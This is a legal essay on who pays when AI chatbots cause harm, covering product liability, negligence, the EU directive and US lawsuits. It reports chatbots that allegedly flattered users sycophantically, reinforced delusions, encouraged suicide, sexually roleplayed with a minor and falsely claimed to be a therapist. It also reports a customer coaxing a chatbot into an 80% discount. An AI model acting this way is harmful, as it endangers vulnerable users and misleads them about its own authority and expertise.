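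Air Canada argued that Moffatt hadn't followed the proper procedure and could have found the correct information elsewhere on the site. It also argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It didn't explain why, and the argument is odd even for human staff, since employers are usually liable for what their employees tell customers. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the airline to mean that its chatbot was legally separate from the company and responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission". Daly (2024) points out in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* that lawyers don't normally appear before this tribunal and that an employee represented the airline.

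Moffatt won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation, not vicarious liability. Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, no different from a static page. Sookman (2024) sets out the steps of the negligence finding in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline owed its customer a duty of care and gave him misleading information because it did not take reasonable care to ensure accuracy. Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, according to Thompson (2024), and interest and fees brought the total to the $812.02 reported in Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me*.

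The decision is a poor guide to what would happen to a careful company. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and Sookman suggests that the airline could have tried to show that it had trained and tested the chatbot properly. He also cites a report that the chatbot did not use AI. If that is correct, the case confirms an old rule about ordinary software and gives little guidance on models that generate their own answers.

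### Apparent authority

The UK taskforce takes a similar approach to false statements by chatbots. Slaughter and May explains that a business that presents a chatbot as speaking for it can be liable for what the chatbot says, but that a court should look for carelessness in the chatbot's design, testing and deployment rather than in the answer itself.

Agency law covers promises through the doctrine of apparent authority. An agent has actual authority to do what the principal has told it to do, and apparent authority to do what the principal's conduct leads a reasonable outsider to believe it may do. For example, a shop that puts a clerk in charge of sales may be bound by a discount he offers, even if the manager privately told him never to give one. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, argues that a branded chatbot in an official customer-service channel gives customers the same impression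 of authority, and that they cannot check its instructions. Courts could hold the company to the chatbot's promise without treating software as a person. Sookman cites a 1972 American case in which an insurer had to honor a renewal that its computer had issued.

But the customer's belief must be reasonable. Hinojosa recounts a social media post about a small British business whose customer reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to offer bigger discounts. The customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds once the discount reached 80%, and the owner canceled it and refunded the deposit. Someone who has to work that hard for a discount can hardly have a reasonable belief that the business meant to offer it. A warning that the chatbot may be wrong could also make reliance less reasonable, although Hinojosa thinks courts shouldn't let standard disclaimers defeat a customer's claim.

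Apparent authority is more useful for discounts than for drug advice, because a court can make a shop honor a price the chatbot quoted but can't make two medicines safe to take together. The pharmacy customer would instead use the doctrine's underlying idea to argue that the chatbot's answer was the chain's own statement.

### California's ban on one defense

California has prohibited an argument much like the one that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in its defense "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the law, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The law, known as AB 316, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Baker Botts.

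The law doesn't make anyone liable, so an injured person still has to prove negligence or establish another ground. Defendants keep their other defenses and may present evidence on causation and foreseeability. They may also point to the fault of other people or companies, according to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws. A developer cannot argue that it isn't liable because the chatbot acted by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the chatbot's answer. The second argument is close to Matthias's, and courts will have to distinguish it from the first.

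The law may have more effect on how juries divide fault. A chatbot is neither a person nor a company, so a defendant presumably cannot ask the jury to assign it a share of the fault. But the mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment sometimes moved the machine's share to the victim, and AB 316 doesn't stop a company from arguing that the customer should have been more careful.

### The pharmacy customer's claim

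If courts accepted the comparison with employees, the customer would have a strong claim. A pharmacist who called the combination safe would normally be negligent, at least if the official label warned against it. The chain put the chatbot on its website to answer such questions, so the answer was clearly within its task. The customer would need an expert to testify about what a competent pharmacist would have told her, but she wouldn't need the companies' test results. A court that used a statistical baseline would want the chatbot's error rate, and she might lose if that rate was lower than a pharmacist's.

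She would also have to identify the employer. The chain and the developer each control part of what the chatbot does, so under Lior's approach both would probably be principals, and the customer could collect from either. If a court insisted on a single principal, the chain would be the better choice, because the chatbot was answering the chain's customers under the chain's name.

Under current law, her position is weaker. In England, she couldn't rely on vicarious liability for the chatbot's answer. She would have to show that the chain had been careless in choosing, testing or supervising the chatbot, unless a court found that the chain owed her a non-delegable duty. If she sued for negligence in California, neither company could defend itself by saying that the chatbot had acted autonomously. Either could still argue that the mistake was unforeseeable, and she would cite the published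 rates of unsafe advice in response.

Even if she won by comparing the chatbot to an employee, the court wouldn't identify anyone who deserved blame. When a pharmacist makes a careless mistake, he is at fault and his employer pays, but here the court would only imagine a pharmacist in the chatbot's place. It would still have found that she was entitled to a better answer, whereas a no-fault agency would decide only that the chatbot's answer had injured her.

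## Product liability, which treats the chatbot as a possibly defective product

Under product liability, makers and sellers pay for injuries that their defective products cause. The pharmacy customer would usually have to show that someone could have built a better chatbot, rather than that a competent pharmacist would have given a better answer, as she would if the chatbot were compared with an employee. Her case would depend largely on what "defective" means for software that learned its behavior from text.

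### Three kinds of defect

In the nineteenth century, an injured person could usually sue only the business that had sold her the product, because courts required a contract between them. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, describes how courts changed this as new technologies brought new dangers. After cars appeared, Judge Benjamin Cardozo's opinion in *MacPherson v. Buick* let injured people sue a manufacturer for negligence even if they had no contract with it. Strict liability came with mass production. Justice Traynor, who had argued for it alone in the exploding-bottle case, wrote the California Supreme Court's opinion in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). A piece of wood had flown out of Greenman's power tool and struck his forehead. The court held that a manufacturer is strictly liable when its defective product injures someone. According to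 SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, the aim was to move the cost of injuries from people powerless to protect themselves to the companies that sell the products.

The American Law Institute put the rule into its Restatements, which summarize American law. The Second Restatement (1965) covered products more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Third (1998) distinguishes three kinds of defect:

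- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own blueprint, like a hairline crack in one bottle. The manufacturer pays however careful it was.
- A design defect is a danger in the blueprint, so every unit has it.
- A warning defect is a missing or inadequate warning about a risk that the manufacturer could have foreseen.

Manufacturing defects should be rare in chatbots, because every copy of a model has the same weights. One could occur if a server loaded damaged weights. The pharmacy customer could argue that the answer she received was a manufacturing defect because the developer never intended it, but every copy was prone to the same mistake, so a court would probably call it a design defect.

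A warning claim is more promising against the developer, if the developer knew that its model missed drug interactions and didn't tell the pharmacy chain. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often presume people would have heeded a proper warning, so the injured person doesn't have to prove it. But telling customers that the chatbot makes mistakes doesn't help them recognize one, so most of the dispute is about design.

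### Two tests for a bad design

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test suits simple failures, but consumers may have no clear idea how safe a complicated product should be.

Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its benefits do not outweigh its risks. The Third Restatement requires the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative design. Sharkey says most courts use some form of the test, but few have adopted a version this demanding. California uses both tests. Under its standard jury instruction on risk-utility, which Ramakrishnan reproduces, jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would have been. Once the injured person shows that the design was a substantial factor in her injury,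 the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot answers from what the model learned in training, and its mistakes injure 20 customers a year at a cost of $50,000 each. A version that first looks up both medicines in their official labels would prevent 12 of these injuries, saving $600,000. It would cost $200,000 a year to run, and it would refuse some harmless questions, an inconvenience valued at $100,000. The safer version's benefits exceed its costs by $300,000, so the existing design is defective. If the lookup cost $700,000 instead, the existing design would not be defective, and the 20 injured customers would get nothing under this test.

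A court deciding a negligence claim would ask almost the same question, whether a reasonable company would have spent $200,000 on the lookup. This is why Ramakrishnan considers "strict" liability for design quite close to negligence. But under strict liability, the customer doesn't have to find out who rejected the lookup or what they knew, and a seller can be liable for a defect that someone else created. The consumer-expectations test is also stricter than negligence, since a design can fail it even if no better one was worth the cost.

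### Product, service or speech

Product liability applies only if the chatbot is a product. Courts have traditionally reserved it for physical goods and judged services by negligence, because services depend on human skill and judgment. They have also been reluctant to treat ideas as products. Sharkey recounts *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which people became severely ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which mushrooms to eat. The court rejected their product liability claim against the publisher. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots use them directly, but the *Winter* court compared the encyclopedia to a book about how to use a chart.

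The pharmacy chatbot's answer seems closer to the chart, because the customer asked about two particular medicines and acted on the reply, rather than reading a general work on pharmacology and drawing her own conclusion.

Courts disagree about whether apps are products, a question that chatbots also raise. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent over addictive features, but the judge had already dismissed the product liability claims, reasoning that a social media platform is not tangible. SCOCAblog contrasts that ruling with two others. A federal court examined platforms feature by feature and allowed some product claims, and a California judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" for Snapchat. In the first major chatbot suit, a federal trial judge treated the chatbot as a product.

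Sharkey argues that courts should ask whether the reasons for product liability apply, especially mass production and the risk of widespread harm. A court in Hawaii refused to treat scuba lessons as a product partly because the business sold them to a small group of customers. ChatGPT is more like an off-the-shelf product, while an AI agent trained on one law firm's files is more like a service. By this reasoning, the pharmacy's chatbot is a product for its customers, because they all use the same one. A companion chatbot that has adapted to one user for six months is harder to classify. On the similar question of personalized social media, SCOCAblog argues that personalized output doesn't change the underlying software, just as a hammer remains a product whatever its owner builds with it.

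### What the design is when a model learned its behavior

Injured people have called sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter users, a design defect. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that users often prefer sycophantic answers, so a developer that trains its model on users' approval may reward flattery. A system prompt can add to the problem. In his example, the prompt instructs the model to put great weight on pleasing the user, and the model endorses the user's psychotic delusions. He accepts that a system prompt is plausibly part of a model's design.

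But he thinks the word fits badly when training produced a behavior that nobody chose. If the prompt was fine and the developer failed to test for sycophancy, the complaint is really about testing, and asking jurors to imagine "an alternative design" may confuse them. Sharkey has replied elsewhere that choices about training data and testing can support a product claim. This is a good reply for sycophancy, because the developer decided which answers to reward, and rewarding agreement is as much a design choice as the shape of a machine part. A rare mistake about two medicines is harder to trace to any such choice.

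The injured person may also need to identify a feasible alternative, such as a different system prompt, a training reward that doesn't favor agreement, or an earlier version of the same model. Alternatives are easier to test for a chatbot than for a car, because experts can rerun the conversation. If the original model endorsed the delusion in 60 of 100 attempts and the alternative did so in 5, that would be good evidence that the design mattered.

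However, an alternative design that challenges users' claims more often might do worse in other conversations, such as by dismissing a woman who really is being followed. Jurors would have to judge the whole design and decide whether people's enjoyment of flattery counts as a benefit. The consumer-expectations test is simpler to apply to extreme cases. Many people may like a flattering chatbot, but few would expect it to confirm that a relative is plotting to kill them.

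### What product liability might do for safety

Product liability appeals to Sharkey mainly because it focuses on the product rather than its developer's opaque practices. Abraham and Sharkey similarly argue that a court can judge an opaque model's design by its results without learning how the model reached a particular answer. But they favor different rules for different uses, so they wouldn't treat all AI as a product.

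Sharkey also argues that the law can handle products that change after sale. In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, the US Supreme Court held that manufacturers of bare-metal turbines could be liable for failing to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. Similarly, a developer could have to warn about dangers that appear after businesses build on its model. If it learned from one pharmacy that its model missed drug interactions, it would have to warn the other pharmacies using the model.

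Sharkey's third argument is that lawsuits bring out information. Drug trials can't reveal every side effect, and the threat of suits encourages manufacturers to keep watching for new ones. She expects the same of AI developers. Ramakrishnan fears that lawsuits may instead discourage developers from investigating a danger, because doing so creates evidence that they knew about it. Drug manufacturers have to run trials before they can sell anything, but American AI developers face no comparable requirement. Sharkey's example therefore supports combining liability with mandatory testing, which she expects to be part of the best arrangement eventually.

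### Monitoring, internal use and bystanders

Ramakrishnan's other objections concern harms that product liability misses, such as those caused by poor monitoring. Suppose software flags suspicious uses of a model, but the employees who are supposed to review the flags ignore them. The model and the software may both be well designed, and the fault would then lie in how the company ran them. If a second AI model did the reviewing, a court would have to decide whether that model was part of the product, which depends on technical details unrelated to how careful the company was.

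Product liability also doesn't cover models that developers use only internally. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that never releases a model but uses it to promote its other chatbots on message boards. There the model encourages a stranger's delusions about his brother, whom the stranger then attacks. Product liability doesn't apply because the developer hasn't sold or distributed the model. It doesn't clearly cover stolen models, or models that developers give away without a commercial motive, either.

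The last objection is that courts still tend to focus on the buyer, even though bystanders can also bring product claims. After bombers turned fertilizer into a weapon, a federal appeals court dismissed a victim's claim because she couldn't show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. A chatbot developer faces the same conflict between buyers and bystanders. Legitimate researchers might reasonably prefer a model without a safeguard against biological weapons if the safeguard would hinder their work, even though everyone else would be safer with it.

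One answer is that injured people can often sue for negligence as well, which covers all these cases. Ramakrishnan agrees, but worries that jurors will treat the two claims as one. A California court reasoned in 1998 that if the design of a Chevrolet Blazer wasn't defective, General Motors could not have been negligent in designing it. That reasoning makes sense for a car that has left the factory, but not for a chatbot that its developer can still monitor and change. Judges could prevent this mistake by telling jurors to consider monitoring separately. The objections are good reasons to keep negligence alongside product liability, but weaker reasons to abandon product liability.

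### When a malfunction is evidence of carelessness

Ramakrishnan proposes letting juries infer carelessness from a plain malfunction, an idea borrowed from product liability. Many states let a jury infer a defect from a malfunction even if nobody can say what went wrong. Negligence law has an older version, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which the majority used in the exploding-bottle case. Ramakrishnan wants courts to apply it when a model behaves egregiously, for example by encouraging a user to kill himself. The injured person wouldn't need an expert to get the case to a jury, though the jury could still find for the company.

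He suggests two possible definitions of a malfunction: the model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it, or it violates a clear expectation of safety. The pharmacy chatbot's answer probably doesn't meet the first definition, because a pharmacist who gave it would normally be careless rather than criminal. It meets the second, because customers clearly expect a pharmacy not to call a dangerous combination safe.

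The rule would help because many people who understand these models well have worked for the developers, own shares in them, or depend on them for access, and may be unwilling to testify against them. But the rule assumes that such behavior usually results from carelessness. This is plausible when a chatbot encourages suicide, which any developer should test for, but less so when it occasionally gives a wrong answer about medicines, because even a careful company's chatbot will do that.

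The customer would still have to show that the carelessness caused her injury. Gabriel Weil argues that this is hard with opaque models, since nobody may know whether more testing would have revealed the mistake. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the requirement. In one well-known case, Judge Guido Calabresi, who also wrote *The Costs of Accidents*, ruled that a jury may infer causation if the careless act made a certain kind of accident more likely and that kind of accident then happened.

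### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and expressly counts software as a product. The preamble to the final text, *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), extends this to software used over the internet and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

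Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning and the needs of its intended users. This wording avoids some of the bias toward buyers, and anyone who suffers a covered injury can claim. The directive also applies to products that a company develops and first uses commercially without selling, so it would plausibly cover Ramakrishnan's message-board model.

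Covered injuries include medically recognized damage to psychological health, so a user could claim for a diagnosable breakdown caused by conversations with a chatbot, even without bodily injury. Purely financial loss and discrimination aren't covered by themselves.

The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the company withholds that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such an injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or its link to the injury is likely. The company can rebut each presumption. These presumptions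 go further than Ramakrishnan's rule, under which the jury may infer carelessness but doesn't have to. The disclosure rule covers only evidence the company has, so a company that never tested its chatbot has little to disclose.

A company can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. That is harder than proving that nobody could have predicted a particular answer, because testing can reveal a chatbot's tendency to make mistakes.

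Another limit may be more useful to chatbot companies. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product, and in 2021 the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not defective even though it had printed harmful health advice. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is also information. The better view is probably that the injured person is complaining about the software that produced the answer. Otherwise the directive would treat AI systems as products but exclude most of what chatbots do.

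The directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 8, 2026. The original text had December 9, which the EU corrected in May 2026. Member states have until December 9 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Only the national laws bind private companies, so people in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old rules for longer. Courts may have to decide when an update turns an older chatbot into a new product.

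The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading center-right member said the EU's AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer would have to pay. The product directive already treats AI and chargers much alike when they cause bodily injuries. A new law would matter more for financial losses, discrimination, and harm during development and testing, which van Sparrentak also wants to cover.

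### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a product liability bill introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September, would define all AI systems as products. Its definition of design includes the choice of training data, testing, and "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could hardly argue that nobody designed its model's sycophancy. The bill covers financial, reputational and emotional harm as well as physical injury. It would stop companies from using their terms and conditions to waive customers' rights, and it would leave stronger state protections in place.

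Under the bill, someone who claims that a design was careless would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A separate provision makes developers strictly liable for a product in a "defective condition", even if they took all possible care. The bill leaves unclear whether people could use this provision to challenge a design without proving an alternative, and how strict the law would be depends on the answer. The bill also judges the product at the time of sale or distribution, which is poorly suited to claims about failures to monitor a chatbot afterward.

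Neither chamber has passed the bill, which BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* shows in committee. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless this Congress enacts it. Two narrower bills followed in October 2026. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. That could help the bystanders Ramakrishnan worries about. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed liability for hacking by AI agents.

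### The pharmacy customer's product claim

In the United States, the customer would first have to persuade the court that the chatbot is a product. The chain would reply that it was giving advice, which is a service. If she succeeded, she would have a good case under the consumer-expectations test. Under the risk-utility test, she could propose alternative designs, such as a chatbot that checks the official labels or one that passes such questions to a pharmacist. Rayeed and colleagues' finding that label lookups raised accuracy would help show that the first design was feasible.

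That evidence counts more against the chain than against the developer, because omitting a drug database may be reasonable in a general-purpose model but is unreasonable in a pharmacy chatbot. To win against the developer, the customer would probably have to show that the model itself was unreasonably prone to such errors or that the developer failed to warn the chain.

In Europe, the chain would count as a manufacturer if it presented the chatbot as its own, and the developer could also be liable if its model was a defective component. If both were liable, the customer could collect the full amount from either. She would argue that calling a dangerous combination safe was an obvious malfunction. If that argument succeeded, the chain would have to prove that the chatbot was not defective.

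Under the AI LEAD Act, a court would have to dismiss a deployer from the suit if the developer was present and able to pay, unless the deployer had substantially modified or misused the product. If the court regarded the licensed model as the product, the chain might be dismissed even though it had left out the lookup, but it might still be liable under state negligence law. If the court regarded the finished chatbot as the product, the chain would itself be a developer.

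Suppose the chain had already built in the lookup, tested it with pharmacists, and chosen the safest design anyone could reasonably offer, but the chatbot still gave one wrong answer. The customer would lose under the risk-utility test. Philosophers also find this kind of company the hardest to blame, so the test mostly makes companies pay when somebody made a poor choice. Only a stricter rule would compensate her, such as the consumer-expectations test, or the European presumption if the chain failed to rebut it.

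## What the chatbot lawsuits have decided so far

At least one real claim resembles that of the invented pharmacy customer. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a Florida pastor who alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, and that he put off care as a result until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. Most other American suits are about suicide, delusions or violence. As of early December 2026, no American jury appears to have decided whether a chatbot company must pay for a death or physical injury.

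So far courts have mostly decided which claims can go forward. A company can ask the judge to dismiss a suit at the start by arguing that the law offers no remedy even if everything the plaintiff (the person suing) alleges is true. The judge rules on that assumption, without hearing evidence. If the suit survives, it moves to discovery, in which each side has to hand over documents and answer questions. The company can then ask for summary judgment by arguing that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. Surviving a motion to dismiss gives the plaintiff access to the company's files and puts pressure on the company to settle, but it proves nothing about what happened.

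### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where people talk to fictional characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the app's operator, along with its two founders and Google, where both had worked. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that the chatbots had engaged her son in sexual roleplay and that one had falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. She said the app had no way of protecting him or notifying an adult when he confided suicidal thoughts. On his last night he wrote to his companion chatbot about coming home to it, and it asked him to. That reply reads as ordinary romantic fiction to anyone who doesn't know what he had written before. Ramakrishnan's example of the tall buildings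 shows the same difficulty.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let every claim proceed except one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The law professor Eric Goldman, who thinks the ruling is dangerous for the whole AI industry, goes through it claim by claim in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025).

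Conway treated the app as a product, but only for claims about defects in the app itself, such as the lack of age checks and of tools for reporting problems. Her ruling did not cover claims about "ideas or expressions within the app." This could weaken the pharmacy customer's claim, which is about what the chatbot told her. She would have to base it on a missing feature instead, such as a lookup of official drug labels.

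On negligence, Conway held that by releasing the app the defendants had "created a foreseeable risk of harm" that they were in a position to control. She didn't ask whether anyone could have predicted the particular messages. Lior recommends this approach to foreseeability. But Conway was assuming that Garcia's allegations were true, and a jury could have found otherwise.

Google's position resembles that of the developer in the pharmacy case. A company that supplies a part can be liable for a defective finished product if it substantially participated in integrating the part and the integration caused the defect. Garcia alleged that Google employees had invented the underlying model. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn (2025), she also alleged that Google gave Character Technologies access to essential technical infrastructure. Conway found these allegations sufficient for the claim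 to proceed. She also allowed a claim that Google had aided the alleged wrongdoing, partly because Google employees had allegedly warned in 2021 that users might read too much into a chatbot's words. A Google spokesperson told Law360 that the two companies were entirely separate and that Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it.

Goldman worries that any developer that lets others build on its model could now be strictly liable for whatever they build. That would be a large change, but the ruling probably doesn't go that far. It relied on allegations of close cooperation, and a developer that merely sells access to a standard model does much less to integrate it into other companies' products.

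In July 2025, Conway refused to let the defendants appeal before trial, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The parties settled in January 2026. ABC17 News reports that the defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, and other judges don't have to follow it.

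### Whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and a court's award of damages counts as government action. Character Technologies therefore argued that the Constitution barred the whole suit. The think tank AEI quotes the company's lawyers as writing that courts have consistently dismissed negligence and product claims against media companies over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide. The lawyers also relied on the right of the app's users to receive the chatbots' output. Garcia wanted a court order changing how the app works, which would have affected millions of other people's conversations.

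Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the model's output was speech, because the defendants hadn't explained why words strung together by a model should count as speech. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis cursory. Goldman says that stringing words together is the definition of speech.

Goldman is probably right about this, and a finding that the output is speech wouldn't necessarily end such a suit. The First Amendment doesn't protect fraud, and a pharmacist who carelessly gives a customer false advice can be liable for negligence even though the advice is speech. The question is whether a chatbot's answer is more like that advice or a novel. An answer about two medicines on a pharmacy's website seems clearly closer to the advice. A conversation with a character from *Game of Thrones*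 is harder to classify because it is fiction but also addresses one reader and responds to what he says.

Goldman also objects to the distinction between the app and the ideas in it. He argues that an app's design is itself expressive, and that nobody can explain why a design is defective without discussing what the app says. This argument is more persuasive for some features than for others. A court can decide whether an app should alert a parent without disapproving of any idea. But reducing sycophancy by training a model to disagree with users more often changes the content of its answers. So the speech defense may be strongest against claims about how a developer trained its model, which are also the claims most likely to affect alignment.

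### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user of a social network posts a lie about a neighbor, the neighbor can sue the user but usually not the network. Social media companies have used the law successfully for decades.

Section 230 fits chatbot companies poorly because a chatbot composes its own sentences. The statute does not protect anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information. During argument in a 2023 case about YouTube, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text would not qualify for protection. A company could reply that the model learned from other people's writing and that the user's prompt shaped the answer. That reply is plausible when a chatbot accurately quotes a web page that is wrong,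 but much weaker when the model invents something or encourages a user in words that nobody else wrote.

National Law Review predicts that AI companies will try the Section 230 defense anyway. It also notes that plaintiffs in social media cases have learned to target design features rather than content, which keeps their claims outside Section 230. The suits against chatbot companies use the same strategy, which also helps against First Amendment defenses.

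### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family when he described his troubles and became his "suicide coach" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

OpenAI filed its answer that November. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI argued that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause the death, that the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI also attributed the death to his misuse of the chatbot, which the company said it could not have foreseen. The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a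 new strategy* (2026) adds that OpenAI called ChatGPT a service rather than a product.

These arguments are mostly about causation. American courts traditionally treated suicide as a person's own choice, so they did not consider someone else's carelessness its legal cause. Many now make exceptions, for example when the defendant had a special duty to prevent the suicide. Earlier suicidal thoughts don't defeat the Raines' claim by themselves, because a careless act can be one of several causes. But the family has to show that Adam would probably have lived if the chatbot had behaved differently, and a long history of suicidal thoughts makes that harder. The 100 referrals could support either side, because they are evidence that a safeguard worked but also that the software detected a crisis more than 100 times while the conversations continued.

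Many similar suits followed. In November 2025, two advocacy groups filed seven in one day on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Their lawyers then asked California's courts to handle these suits and the Raines' together. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, calls their motion partisan but useful. Five of the eight cases in the motion involve the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

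San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) granted the request for coordination on February 3 and added four more suits, making twelve. OpenAI had supported the request, while Matthew Raine and another plaintiff had opposed it. The order paused the cases until a judge took charge of them and did not decide whether any of the claims had merit. The proceeding is titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, though whether ChatGPT is a product is one of the parties' main disputes.

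The number of suits has grown quickly. At a July hearing, lawyers told the court that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. By December 1 there were 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the parties were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The coordinated cases appear to have produced no ruling on the strength of the claims and no trial date so far.

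In one of the newest suits, Charbel Habib, an engineer in Lebanon, alleges that after his 15-year-old son Mathias mentioned reading a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT drew the boy, unprompted, into months of conversation about suffering and death. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says that Mathias had no history of mental illness. If so, OpenAI couldn't point to earlier suicidal thoughts, as it did in the Raines' case. But a court may find it harder to call philosophical conversation a defect, and the First Amendment protects ideas like Stoic views about death.

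### Killings, and the duty to warn

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. The complaints allege that he had talked to ChatGPT for hundreds of hours and that it reinforced his belief that his family and friends were watching him and trying to kill him. A suit over his mother's death became part of the coordinated cases in California. His estate sued separately in federal court, in *Lyons v. OpenAI*.

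OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause *Lyons* because the state court was already dealing with the same events. He refused in April 2026, without deciding whether OpenAI was liable. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that federal courts give way to state courts only in exceptional circumstances, and that Seeborg doubted the state case would settle everything. A failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about. OpenAI might have known that its chatbot could worsen suicidal thoughts without knowing that it could make a user dangerous to others, or the reverse.

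Bystanders face a further difficulty because American negligence law generally doesn't require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. The law makes exceptions for special relationships. In *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case, the court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it had no means of knowing his plans and didn't owe anyone a warning that might have stopped him.

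Some users confide in a chatbot as they would in a psychotherapist, and although the company isn't one, it can search their conversations automatically. If its software had flagged a user as a likely attacker, the company could hardly claim that it had no way of knowing. A duty that arises only once the company knows of the danger could reward it for not looking, which is a version of Ramakrishnan's worry about testing. The plaintiff can avoid this problem if the chatbot actively encouraged the shooting, because she is then complaining about what OpenAI's software did, and not only about OpenAI's failure to stop somebody else.

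More such suits are pending. Edelson (2026), a plaintiffs' law firm, says it filed seven in April for families affected by a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

### The states' suits

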